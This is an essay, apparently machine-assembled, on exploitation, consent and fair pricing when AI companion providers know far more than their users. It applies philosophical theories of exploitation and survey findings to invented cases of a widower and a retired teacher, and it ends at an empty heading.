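# Exploitation and consent when AI systems know far more than their users

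## What do exploitation, consent and informational advantage mean when one party is an AI system?

Many people go to AI chatbots for company, comfort and advice as well as for facts. The company behind a chatbot often has far more information than the user about the topic, the user and how the product works. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when a stronger party's advantage makes a deal exploitative or invalidates the weaker party's consent. They developed their answers mostly by considering employers, lenders, doctors and lawyers. Those answers are harder to apply to chatbots because a machine writes the replies, but a company profits from them.

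Suppose a widower pays $10 a month for a chatbot that writes to him in the style of his late wife, which he set up with her old messages. He talks to it most evenings, sleeps better than before, and would be distressed to lose it. Nobody lied to him, and he clicked "agree" without reading past the first screen of the terms.

The case is fictional but plausible. In *Remember You* (2026), a study of people who use such "deadbots", mourners valued being able to talk privately at any hour, partly because they feared exhausting their friends. When one participant told a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend replied that she had to move forward. The mourners also worried about depending on the software and being hurt again. Users of Character.AI, a service for building and talking to chatbot characters, gave similarly mixed accounts in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*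 (2026). One user who had made a bot of a dead dog said it comforted them but also made them miss her. Another compared the practice to talking at a grave, and some feared that the bot would replace their real memories. These accounts show that some people do find comfort in the bots, but not how common this is.

### The parties and what they exchange

Unlike a mourner who talks at a grave, the widower has a contract with a provider, the company that builds or deploys the system and profits from its use. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) points out that a commercial product adds this provider to the bond between the living and the dead, along with subscription terms, data retention and technical dependence.

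| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| User | A fee, or attention to advertising; hours of conversation; personal data | Comfort, company, advice |
| AI system | The replies | The user's messages, but no payment |
| Provider | The model, computing power, storage and upkeep | Income, data it may use to improve the product, a lasting customer |
| Third party, such as an advertiser | Payment to the provider | The user's attention, perhaps a recommendation |

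Most users pay no money. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, of whom more than 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. Anything the provider gains from the rest must come from other sources, such as their data, their attention or the chance that they will subscribe later.

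The widower also hands over his wife's data, because she wrote half of those messages, and she can't agree to anything. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes a more aggressive version of the trade, in which a company builds an avatar of someone's late grandfather without asking anyone, then offers to let the family talk to it for $9.99 a month. The widower sought out the service himself, which makes his case harder to judge and more typical of how people come to use chatbots.

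### How many people use chatbots for support

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*). About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Twenty per cent of adults used them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

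*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a much larger number, 27% of US adult internet users. Much of the gap is explained by the centre's definition, which counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Pew's figures are the better guide to how many people rely on chatbots emotionally. The Elon survey is more useful for its findings within that broad group, with the caution that it sampled 1,000 people from online panels and had a margin of error of 3.68 points (Rainie and Husser, 2026, methodology).

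In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. A general-purpose chatbot can evidently serve as an AI companion, meaning a system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the provider sold it for that. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, likewise finds no meaningful policy distinction between products marketed as companions and other chatbots that people use as companions.

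Figures from elsewhere are higher than Pew's. JCOTS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In that survey, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a companion were lonelier on average. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led these users to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

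### Exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them for one's own benefit. The advantage has to be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that a chess player who uses an opponent's weak defence takes advantage of it fairly. Somebody also has to gain. The encyclopedia contrasts medical students whom senior staff insult with medical interns who work long hours for low pay. The insults are abusive, but nobody profits from them in any normal sense, while hospitals or patients plausibly gain from the interns' cheap labour. A chatbot that upset the widower to no one's advantage would be a bad product, but it would not be exploiting him.

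Exploitation is harmful when it leaves the victim worse off than before, and worse off than they were entitled to be. It is mutually beneficial when it leaves the victim better off than no transaction would, but worse off than a fair one would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who buys a bottle of water for $1,000. She values her life at more than $1,000, so she gains, but most people still think the seller took unfair advantage of her.

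Suppose, using invented figures, that the widower would pay at most $40 a month for his chatbot, and that it costs the provider $4 a month to run. The deal creates a surplus of $36, which is the total gain to both sides compared with no deal. At a price of $10, he gets $30 of the surplus and the provider gets $6. If the provider sees how attached he is and raises the price to $38, his share falls to $2 and the provider's rises to $34. He is still better off than with no deal, but if $10 was the fair price, he is $28 a month worse off than under a fair deal. Philosophers disagree about what makes a price or a split fair, and so about whether $38 would be exploitative.

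The no-deal baseline is also less stable here than in the desert example. When the widower signed up, "no deal" meant grieving without a chatbot. Six months later, it means losing something he talks to every evening, and research that *Beloved Afterlives* cites treats the loss or deletion of an AI companion as a relational event in its own right. A price of $38 may look acceptable compared with cancelling now but poor compared with never having started. Anyone who reports that a user "benefits" from a companion has to specify which comparison they mean.

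The exploitation discussed so far has been transactional, meaning that it occurs within one deal between two parties. Exploitation can also be structural, when the rules of an institution or market unfairly benefit one group to the disadvantage of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Gabriel Wollner's version, in which a structure is exploitative if people in a certain position within it must take unfair advantage of others to maximise revenue. A market that paid providers mainly for holding users' attention might fit that description, even if no manager intended to profit from widowers. The encyclopedia also distinguishes the source of a vulnerability from the party that profits from it. The provider caused neither the widower's bereavement nor his friends' impatience, but it could still be exploiting him, just as the water seller can exploit a hiker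 he didn't strand.

### Consent

Valid consent is agreement, given with enough understanding and freedom, that changes what the other party may permissibly do. According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers almost universally accept that consent can make an impermissible act permissible. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the examples of a dentist who pulls a tooth and a broker who sells a client's shares, both of whom would violate someone's rights without consent. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) describes this change in what is permissible as a release from duties.

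The widower's click gave the provider permission to charge his card. It is less clear that he also agreed to let the provider keep his wife's messages indefinitely, analyse his moods, train later models on his conversations, or use his attachment to time a price rise. These are separate permissions, and he may have validly given some and not others.

Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, list five widely accepted conditions for valid consent: competence, disclosure of the relevant information, understanding, voluntariness, and an outward token of agreement, which here is the user's click. Competence is rarely the problem for adults. Bromwich and Millum argue that the power to give consent requires only the capacity to value things, which many people with moderate dementia keep. The right to have others respect a decision, and not override it for the person's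 own good, requires the greater capacity to be responsible for that decision. A grieving adult ordinarily has both capacities. Children are a harder case. Bromwich and Millum think a typical eight-year-old can buy a toy or agree to a hug, but this leaves open whether the same child could agree to months of intimate conversation with a commercial product.

For adults, most of the difficulty with consent lies in disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* reasonably calls the content of the understanding requirement "mysterious", because a patient must understand something about a tooth extraction, but nobody expects them to know what the dentist knows. In *Consent*, Simmons (1998) says agreement is not voluntary if it is obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or unfair bargaining advantage.

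Including exploitation on that list causes a problem. If exploitation always makes consent involuntary, nobody can validly consent to an exploitative deal. Yet many discussions of mutually beneficial exploitation concern people like the hiker, who seems to know exactly what she is agreeing to. It is clearer to ask separately whether the widower validly permitted what the provider did and whether the provider took unfair advantage of him. He might have understood every term and still paid an unfair price, or he might have paid a fair price without understanding what he was buying.

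### Three informational advantages

"The AI knows more than the user" can mean several things, and they bear on consent differently.

Knowledge of the subject is the most familiar kind of informational advantage. A chatbot can draw on more medicine, tax law or bereavement research than almost any user has read, which is usually why people ask it. Doctors and mechanics have the same advantage over their customers. The advantage alone isn't objectionable, because sharing the knowledge is the service. It becomes a problem when the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one and the provider would gain from the bad one.

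An AI system learns more about its user as they talk. The widower's messages reveal when he is loneliest and which memories move him, and a provider with many bereaved customers could predict what he will do next by comparing him with the others. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 39% of the companion group had told AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private, so at least about 8% had confided without that trust. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the personalisation that makes assistants especially helpful also leaves people open to inappropriate influence. Most of them were researchers at Google DeepMind, which is itself part of a provider.

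Knowledge of the system's design and aims covers what the provider trained the model to do, what its tests showed, whether it adjusted the product to keep people talking, and who pays for a recommendation. A customer can usually tell roughly what a mechanic wants and how the mechanic earns money, but the widower can't tell this about his chatbot. Asking the chatbot helps little, because the provider can also shape its answers about itself. JCOTS describes companies that guard their data, testing reports and product access so closely that even governments and independent researchers must gather their own evidence slowly and often indirectly. Developers often can't establish why a model produced a particular reply, so the provider's advantage lies more in knowing its own goals, data and test results than in knowing the model's inner workings.

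This knowledge is also split between the model and the provider's employees. The model processes what the widower confides, which no employee may ever read, while the employees know next year's prices, which the model may have no access to. He faces the full advantage only if the provider combines the two, for example by letting the system use what he has confided to decide when to offer him a more expensive plan.

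### Epistemic and emotional leverage

An informational advantage becomes epistemic leverage only when it gives someone power over another person's choices. Emotional leverage is power over a person's choices that comes from their attachment, trust or fear of loss. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what the user would do if they knew everything relevant. If the widower would switch on hearing that a rival sells the same service for $6, the provider's leverage is epistemic. If he knows about the rival and knows that he is writing to software, but still pays $38 because leaving would feel like losing his wife again, the leverage is emotional.

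Some users see their situation clearly. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is "good at making me feel like it does", and added, "That's what it is paid to do", although it is the provider that gets the money. The centre also asked its companion group how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Twenty-four per cent said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Most of them had probably never faced this loss, so their answers are guesses, but they suggest that strong emotional leverage exists over a minority of users, perhaps a quarter of this broad group.

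The two kinds of leverage, epistemic and emotional, can reinforce each other. The more a user confides, the better the system's replies fit them, and better replies may deepen the user's attachment and lead them to confide more. Gabriel and colleagues therefore hold that relationships with AI assistants should not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". For roughly similar human relationships, the law has the doctrine of undue influence, which lets courts undo a transaction that came from the abuse of trust or dependence. Better disclosure would weaken a provider's epistemic leverage but would do much less to reduce its emotional leverage, because the widower already knows that his wife is not writing the replies.

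## How can a deal that benefits both sides be unfair?

Even at $38 a month, the widower and his provider both benefit. Anyone who calls the deal unfair has to say what a fair one would have given him. Philosophers have proposed conflicting standards, so a price that is generous by one can be exploitative by another.

### Two baselines

The hiker who paid $1,000 for water is far better off than if the seller had walked past her without making a deal, but $995 worse off than if he had charged a fair price of, say, $5.

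Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation: A primer*, gives a similar case. Two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, who now does all the work. The owner ends up with 100 units and the worker with 6. The worker has one unit more than before, but an equal split would have given each of them 53.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that little depends on how one words the complaint. One can say that the water seller helped the hiker less than he should have, or that he left her worse off than she should have been, and the moral verdict is the same. Far more depends on which deal counts as fair. What would have happened without the sale is roughly a matter of fact, while what should have happened depends on a theory of fairness. (It is a further question whether an unfair but helpful deal can be worse than no deal, which the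 nonworseness claim denies. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's grounding problem* (2024), even disputes that unfair division is what makes exploitation wrong.)

The theories are easiest to compare on one invented case. A retired teacher talks to an AI companion every evening. She would pay at most $60 a month for it, and it costs the provider $5 a month to supply. In a competitive market, buyers who were well informed and under no pressure would pay $12. The provider infers from her chats that she will pay $50, and charges her that. The surplus is $55 whatever the price, which only determines how the two sides divide it.

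| Monthly price | Teacher's gain | Provider's gain | Teacher's share of surplus | Product of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $48 | $7 | 87% | 336 |
| $30 | $30 | $25 | 55% | 750 |
| $32.50 | $27.50 | $27.50 | 50% | 756.25 |
| $50 | $10 | $45 | 18% | 450 |

At $50, she is $10 better off than she would be without the companion and $38 worse off than at the market price.

### Dividing the surplus

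Perhaps the simplest idea is that each side should get half the surplus, which would make the teacher's fair price $32.50. At $50 she gets less than a fifth of the surplus, which looks exploitative. At $30 she gets more than half, so she has no grounds for complaint.

The hiker's case is a serious problem for the idea that fairness means equal shares. Suppose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that the hiker values staying alive at $1 million. The water is worth almost nothing to the seller, so the sale creates a surplus of about $1 million, and at a price of $1,000 she gets 99.9% of it. If the idea were right, she would be exploiting the seller, and the fair price would be around $500,000. Few current theories of exploitation rely on equal division, largely because of cases like this.

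Equal division would also let a provider raise the "fair" price just by making its users more dependent. If a year of nightly conversation raised the value of the next month to the teacher from $60 to $200, the equal-split price would rise from $32.50 to $102.50, even though the service and its cost had not changed.

A more refined way to divide the surplus comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over no deal, measured in utility, or how much each of them values the outcome. If every extra dollar matters as much as the last to both the teacher and the provider, the product peaks at a price of $32.50, which splits the surplus equally. But if the teacher cares most about her first few dollars of gain, so that her utility is the square root of her gain *g* in dollars, the product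 becomes √*g* × (55 − *g*), which peaks when *g* is a third of 55. The price is then about $41.67, because in Nash's solution a person who mainly wants to be sure of getting some deal gets a smaller share of the surplus.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions he thought any bargainer would accept, one of which is that parties in identical positions get identical gains. The political philosopher Brian Barry added that an arbitrator whom both sides would agree to hire must give them roughly what they could get by bargaining. These arguments give good reason to expect rational people to reach such a deal, but much weaker reason to think it fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist who needs cash at once because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. Her phone might fetch $1,000 if she had time to sell it, but she has found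 only one buyer and would accept $100. Her desperation lowers the Nash price, because the calculation takes her position without a deal as given, however she came to be in it. This is a flaw in a standard for AI companions, because the provider may itself have made life without the product harder to bear.

### Basic needs

A different approach is to ask whether each side gets enough. Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, imagines a tycoon who sells an artwork to a billionaire without bothering to have it appraised. If the billionaire gets a bargain, he doesn't seem to exploit the tycoon, at least not in the way that some employers exploit sweatshop workers. Snyder suspects that people worry about the workers because the workers are desperate, not because the gains are unequal.

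Snyder argues that we exploit people when we profit from them while disregarding unmet basic needs that we have a duty to meet. He thinks employers should therefore pay a wage that covers their workers' basic needs. This duty is stronger the more the workers depend on that employer, but it doesn't require employers to give up so much that they fall into need themselves. If competition makes a full living wage impractical, it can be permissible to pay wages that only move towards it. The philosopher Ruth Sample similarly holds that exploiters fail to respect a person's value when they treat that person's unmet needs as an opportunity for profit.

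Snyder wrote about wages, so his account needs some adjustment to apply to a subscription. If the teacher has a good pension, she can pay $50 a month and still meet her basic needs, so the provider doesn't exploit her. If she has to choose between the companion and heating, even $12 might be too much. If companionship is itself a basic need, and she gets nearly all of hers from this provider, Snyder's emphasis on dependence suggests that the provider owes her more than it owes a casual user.

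Meeting someone's basic needs doesn't make a price fair. A buyer can pay a rich yacht owner an unfairly low price, and two very poor people can trade fairly although neither can meet the other's needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of someone buying an apple from a stallholder. A needs-based account can't require the buyer to meet the stallholder's needs for a year, and even a day's worth seems too much if she has many customers. A $12-a-month subscription to an AI companion raises the same difficulty, because nobody can say how much of a lonely person's need for company it ought to meet. Basic needs are more useful for explaining why some exploitation is especially bad than for identifying a fair price.

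### The price in a competitive market

John Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in famine-struck Dunkirk than in Ostend, so long as buyers could afford it, because the higher price was the going rate there. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. The anchor's price would depend on one buyer's trouble rather than general supply and demand. The teacher's provider sets her price in much the same way as the anchor seller, except that it learned of her trouble from her own messages.

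Alan Wertheimer developed the best-known modern version of this view in 1996. Actual market prices can be unfair, so he judged fairness against the price a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is under undue pressure or knows more than the other. He thought that at this price, neither party takes special unfair advantage of defects in the other's decision-making or special vulnerabilities in the other's situation. He didn't claim the price would be just in every respect.

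Wertheimer's test gives the right answer for the hiker, since well-supplied buyers pay very little for water. For the teacher, the fair price is $12, so at $50 the provider overcharges her by $38. At $30 she gets more than half the surplus, but by this test the provider still overcharges her by $18. Any price between $12 and $32.50 is therefore unfair to her by Wertheimer's test but not by equal division.

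Wertheimer's test is harder to apply to a real AI companion. Another company can sell a similar chatbot, but not one that remembers the teacher's last two years of conversation unless she can transfer her records. Applying the test therefore requires deciding whether the hypothetical market lets her transfer them. If it doesn't, her provider is still the only seller of what she wants, so the market isn't very competitive.

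The most important objection to Wertheimer concerns information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, information is itself a good that takes time and money to acquire, and people may profit from having it. Students pay universities because professors know more than they do, and that gap in knowledge doesn't by itself make the price unfair. Pressure doesn't always make a price unfair either. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, but the seller hasn't wronged her.

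This objection works well for an AI provider's knowledge of medicine or tax law, which is part of what the user pays for, but it is much less convincing for the $50 price. The provider uses its estimate of what the teacher will pay to charge her more for the companion, and doesn't sell her the estimate itself. It also built that estimate from conversations she had for company. A defender of the provider could reply that shopkeepers have always sized up their customers, and that the same technique can help poorer ones. A student who values the companion at only $8 won't buy it at $12, but a provider that can tell this might offer it to him for $7 and still cover its $5 cost. That benefit justifies discounts for people who would otherwise go without, but it doesn't justify charging the teacher $50, because she would have bought the companion at $12 anyway.

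Others object that competitive prices can be exploitative. Snyder notes that where many unskilled workers compete for few jobs, the competitive wage may not be enough to live on, even if nobody is misinformed or rushed. Vrousalis describes a society with many women and few men, in which women do long, arduous work raising babies while men work little and earn high salaries. The markets are competitive, but the men still seem to exploit the women. He also thinks that a noncompetitive price needn't be exploitative, as when a very poor seller overcharges a customer he knows to be very rich.

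One response is that pressure and unequal information make a price unfair only when they have an unjust source. The fair price would then be the price in a just market, and finding it would require a theory of justice.

### Prior injustice

Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. One party exploits another when that injustice makes the first gain more from their deal, and the second gain less, than they otherwise would have. On his account, an employer who pays a worker $2 an hour exploits her if the wage is that low because someone unjustly shut her out of other jobs, but not if her skills would fetch only $2 anyway.

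On Steiner's view, the teacher's loneliness alone doesn't make the deal exploitative, since loneliness usually isn't the result of anyone's injustice. The provider does exploit her if it had no right to analyse her chats for pricing, or if it illegally drove its rivals out of business. Without that injustice she would have paid $12, so the $38 is an exploitative gain. Whether the price is exploitative therefore depends on how the provider became able to charge it, and in this case on what the teacher agreed to when she signed up.

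John Roemer looks at the distribution of property across a whole society. His basic test is to imagine a group withdrawing from society with an equal share of its transferable assets, such as land and machines. Capitalists exploit workers if the workers' withdrawal would leave the workers better off and the capitalists worse off, and if the capitalists dominate the workers. If AI users withdrew with an equal share of the data centres and models, they would very likely gain and the owners would lose. But this would be true whether the price was $12 or $50, so Roemer's theory can't show what is wrong with charging the teacher more than other customers.

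Many philosophers think that exploitation doesn't need a prior injustice. In Vrousalis's central example (*Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, 2013), someone finds a person in a pit and could easily pull her out, but will do so only if she pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. She may even have turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits. Nobody treated her unjustly before the rescuer arrived, but he still exploits her. In Matt Zwolinski's reverse case, an arsonist burns down someone's house and a builder charges the normal price to replace it. The builder profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

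Defenders of the historical view can reply that failing to help victims of bad luck is an injustice, which covers a woman who falls overboard by accident but not one who jumps. Or they can accept that people who cause their own trouble have a weaker claim to favourable terms, since otherwise they could take risks at other people's expense. Neither reply fully removes the impression that the rescuer at the pit behaves badly. The dispute matters less for AI companions, because few people would say that bereaved or lonely users caused their own grief or loneliness.

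### Vulnerability and domination

Robert Goodin holds that the source of someone's vulnerability doesn't matter. He describes exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", and says it violates a duty to protect the vulnerable. In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) agrees that using another person's vulnerability for one's own ends is usually bad, even when that person consents, but denies that it must be unjust. He thinks a fundamentally just society could still be full of exploitation.

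Goodin's account fits the teacher's case, because the provider found out that she was lonely and charged her more for it. However, vulnerability alone is too broad a test. A surgeon earns a good living from other people's diseased livers, and a gardener from their neglected patios, without wronging anyone. Vrousalis adds that the same act can both protect and exploit someone. If the only way to hide a man from a killer is to employ him in a factory on sweatshop terms, the factory owner protects him by exploiting him. Similarly, an AI companion might help an isolated user through a terrible winter but charge an outrageous price.

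Vrousalis therefore looks at power. In his sense, a person is vulnerable to someone else if she lacks something she needs in order to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. Exploitation, for him, is using such power to enrich oneself in a way that amounts to domination. Disrespect separates domination from ordinary power, and he tests for it by asking whether people could openly state their reasons for an act to those it affects without cause for shame or guilt. A provider could tell the teacher that $12 covers its running costs and a share of the cost of training the model, but would find it harder to tell her that she pays $50 because her messages show how lonely she is.

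The domination account can distinguish cases that price-based theories treat alike. If the teacher could switch to an equally good companion tomorrow but hasn't bothered, $50 may be a bad price, but she isn't at the provider's mercy. If only this provider holds her history and she would be distraught without it, the provider might dominate her even at $12, for instance by threatening to delete the companion unless she accepts new terms. Vrousalis accepts the implication that an offer can be fair and still exploitative.

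Richard Arneson thinks this is a mistake. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, which is a kind of vulnerability, but he seems to do nothing wrong unless his price is also unfair. Vrousalis can answer that a hungry customer on an ordinary street has other places to eat, so the seller doesn't dominate her. Arneson's point is harder to answer when the only seller charges a modest price. Most people would probably say such a seller has the power to exploit his customers but hasn't done so.

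### What people count as exploitation

Until recently, philosophers tested these theories mostly against their own reactions to imaginary cases. For *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public. Participants read short scenarios about people making, buying and selling mugs and rated each from 0 (not at all exploitative) to 100. The study collected more than 23,000 ratings.

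The registered plan for the study, *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (2022), describes a pool of 31 scenarios. Every participant first saw the same two control scenarios and then a random selection of the others. The researchers varied whether one side gained more and whether one side used its power, along with features such as luck, unmet basic needs, disrespect and whether the power had an unjust source. They recruited philosophers through blogs, a mailing list and direct emails, and the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, mainly in Britain and the United States.

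Most participants gave the lowest rating to trades in which both sides gained equally and neither had special power. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Power that came from an injustice made a trade seem even worse, while disrespect and bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers gave slightly more weight to power, and the public gave slightly more to unequal outcomes and disrespect, but Ferguson and colleagues found the two groups far more alike than different.

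The results favour mixed theories over those that rely on price or power alone. They also raise some difficulty for Vrousalis, because disrespect is central to his account of domination but only weakly affected the ratings. Ferguson himself defends a mixed theory, in which exploiters must gain unfairly and must also believe, or be at fault for not believing, that their gain wrongs the other person.

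People on the political left and right also gave similar answers, according to Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026). In that article, the researchers present the findings as a vindication of the left's critique of economic relations. That seems too strong, because the survey shows that people broadly agree on what exploitation is, but they could still disagree about how much of it exists in any real economy.

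The pattern suggests that many people would call the teacher's $50 price exploitative, since the provider gets 82% of the surplus and has power over her. Reactions to the $30 price are harder to predict because she gets slightly more of the surplus than the provider does. These are guesses, because a trade in mugs involves no attachment and no seller who has read the buyer's private thoughts. A shared concept makes it harder to dismiss either power or price as irrelevant, though it doesn't prove that a moral theory is correct.

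### When users pay in data or attention

Most chatbot users pay no subscription, so there is no price to compare with $12 or $32.50. Judging a free service requires different facts under each theory.

| Standard of fairness | What one would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Equal shares or Nash bargaining | What the user's data and attention earn the provider, what giving them up costs the user, and what the service costs to supply |
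| Basic needs | Whether the user goes short of sleep, money or human company, and how far they rely on this provider |
| Competitive price | What informed people would accept in return for the same data and attention if they could easily go elsewhere |
| Prior injustice | How the provider got its data and market position, and what terms it would offer otherwise |
| Protecting the vulnerable | How vulnerable the user is, and whether the provider earns more because of it |
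| Domination | Whether the user could leave with their history, and whether the provider could openly give its reasons |

Some of these facts are hard to quantify even in principle. An hour of conversation is a loss to the teacher if it keeps her from seeing a friend, but it is what she wants if she would otherwise have sat alone. The value of her data is also hard to measure, because one person's chats add almost nothing to a model trained on millions of them, although the whole collection may be worth a great deal. Her contribution looks trivial if we measure it by what the provider would lose without her, and larger if we divide the collection's value by the number of users.

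The competitive-price test is probably the easiest to approximate. If several companies offered the same companion free with advertising or for $12 without it, the $12 would be a rough price for the user's attention. But the comparison would be misleading if users didn't know what the free version did with their conversations.

Vrousalis's definition of economic exploitation is harder to apply here, because it requires one party to appropriate the other's labour or its fruits. A subscriber who pays $50 doesn't obviously work for the provider, though a user whose conversations improve the next model might. His broader definition of exploitation avoids this problem because it requires only that the provider use a person's vulnerability for a net benefit.

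Whether a deal is fair also depends on how long a period one counts as part of it. Suppose the teacher used a free version for a year before she started paying. Advertising brought in $9 a month and the service cost $5 to provide, so the provider gained $4. She valued the service at $60 a month and would have paid $8 to avoid the advertising and keep her chats private, so she gained $52. Each month was an excellent bargain for her. But if the provider used that year to learn that she would later pay $50 a month, the free months also enabled it to overcharge her by $38 a month. After six months at that price, she would have paid $228 more than at the market rate.

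## If the user agrees and benefits, can the deal still be wrong?

By the market test, the provider overcharges the retired teacher by $38 a month. But the provider could point out that she agreed to pay $50, that she is still $10 better off than without the companion, and that it had no duty to offer her one. If it had never built the product, she would have had no grounds for complaint, so it seems odd that selling it to her on terms that leave her better off could be wrong.

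### The nonworseness claim

This defence relies on a principle philosophers call the nonworseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them if both sides gain, both consent and the deal harms nobody else (Kates 2022, *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a fourth condition, that the stronger party has a right not to deal at all. The claim comes from Wertheimer, who presented it as the defence of an imaginary exploiter. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci 2019) points out that he didn't accept it himself.

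Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, turned the difficulty into a precise puzzle, which Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, restates. Suppose a stranger called Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. You have the money, but you will give it to him only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without a day off. Bob would leap at the offer. Four statements about this case all seem true:

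1. It is wrong to make Bob this offer.
2. It is permissible to keep your money and do nothing.
3. If one option is wrong and another is permissible, you ought to choose the permissible one over the wrong one.
4. It is not the case that you ought to do nothing rather than make Bob the offer, because doing nothing leaves him blind.

The claims can't all be true. The first three imply that you ought to let Bob go blind rather than hire him on these terms, which contradicts the fourth.

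### Which statement is false?

Horton rejects the second. He argues that it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm if you can do so without making yourself or anyone else worse off and without violating any moral constraint. Bob's labour is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could offer him shorter hours in decent conditions and still break even. Since you would be no worse off, it would be wrong to simply keep the money.

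Horton's principle implies that if the companion spares the teacher serious loneliness, the provider would be wrong to refuse to supply it at about $5 a month, the price at which it breaks even. Muñoz objects that a break-even deal isn't always available. Legal or market complications might mean you can only keep the money, exploit Bob or give him the $1,000 outright. The puzzle then returns, because giving away $1,000 is costly and therefore optional.

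Others reject the fourth statement. On their view, nobody has to make a deal, but anyone who does must make it on fair terms. Wertheimer and Ferguson describe the duty not to exploit in this conditional way. In 2016 Ferguson proposed replacing the nonworseness claim with the weaker claim that whenever a mutually beneficial deal is possible, at least one such deal is better than no deal. This allows a fair deal to rank above no deal and an unfair deal to rank below it. The provider could have charged the teacher $12, so charging her $50 can be worse than never offering her the companion. The drawback is that doing nothing for Bob also ranks above hiring him, although he would much rather have his sight.

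Muñoz rejects the third statement. In his example, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose both your arms. You may save neither, since nobody has to make such a sacrifice. But saving only one would be wrong, even though leaving both to die would be no better, because the sacrifice can't justify saving one child when saving both would require nothing more. Muñoz writes that a right not to transact "doesn't entail a right to exploit".

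This is probably the best reply, because it keeps the ordinary judgements about Bob and gives up only an abstract principle. The nonworseness claim is persuasive largely because people assume that an act must be permissible if it is at least as good as a permissible one. Adam Bailey, who wrote about "better-than-permissible acts", and many other philosophers doubt the claim. But Muñoz concedes that he has shown only how exploitation that benefits everyone could be wrong. He hasn't explained why it is wrong, or why you have no right to enrich yourself at Bob's expense.

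### Wrong, but best left alone

Faraci offers part of that explanation. He imagines an owner who could easily pay an employee enough to live on but pays him much less, knowing the employee has no better option. Critics think duties that arise only within a deal are bizarre because they seem to penalise generosity, like a rule that anyone who gives to charity must give 10% of their income. Faraci answers that the charity rule involves only one value, the good of helping people. An employer and a worker also create something together, and the question of how to divide it fairly arises only once they do.

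Faraci also thinks outsiders should often leave such deals alone. He combines three principles: helping people is optional, it is wrong to divide gains unfairly when one could permissibly divide them fairly, and it is wrong to force someone to do what they may refuse. The owner can pay fairly, so it is wrong for him to underpay, but outsiders may not force him to hire anyone. If they can only allow the job or end it, ending it would hurt the worker they want to protect.

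However, outsiders usually have more options than that, and Faraci acknowledges that some critics of sweatshops would say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a state forbids a monopolist to charge an exorbitant price, the monopolist may charge a reasonable one instead. The teacher's provider would probably do the same, since it would still earn $7 a month from her if it charged $12. The case for leaving the deal alone would be stronger if the provider barely covered its costs.

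*Better but Wrong* (Faraci 2025) gives a newer version of the puzzle. Barbara could open a factory in a poor country and pay wages that are unfair but still better than any local alternative. One can say that opening the factory would have a better outcome than doing nothing, yet be a worse act. But if Barbara couldn't afford to pay more, opening it would surely be the better act too. One reply is that the low wage wouldn't be exploitative if she couldn't pay more.

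### Can the teacher waive her claim to a fair price?

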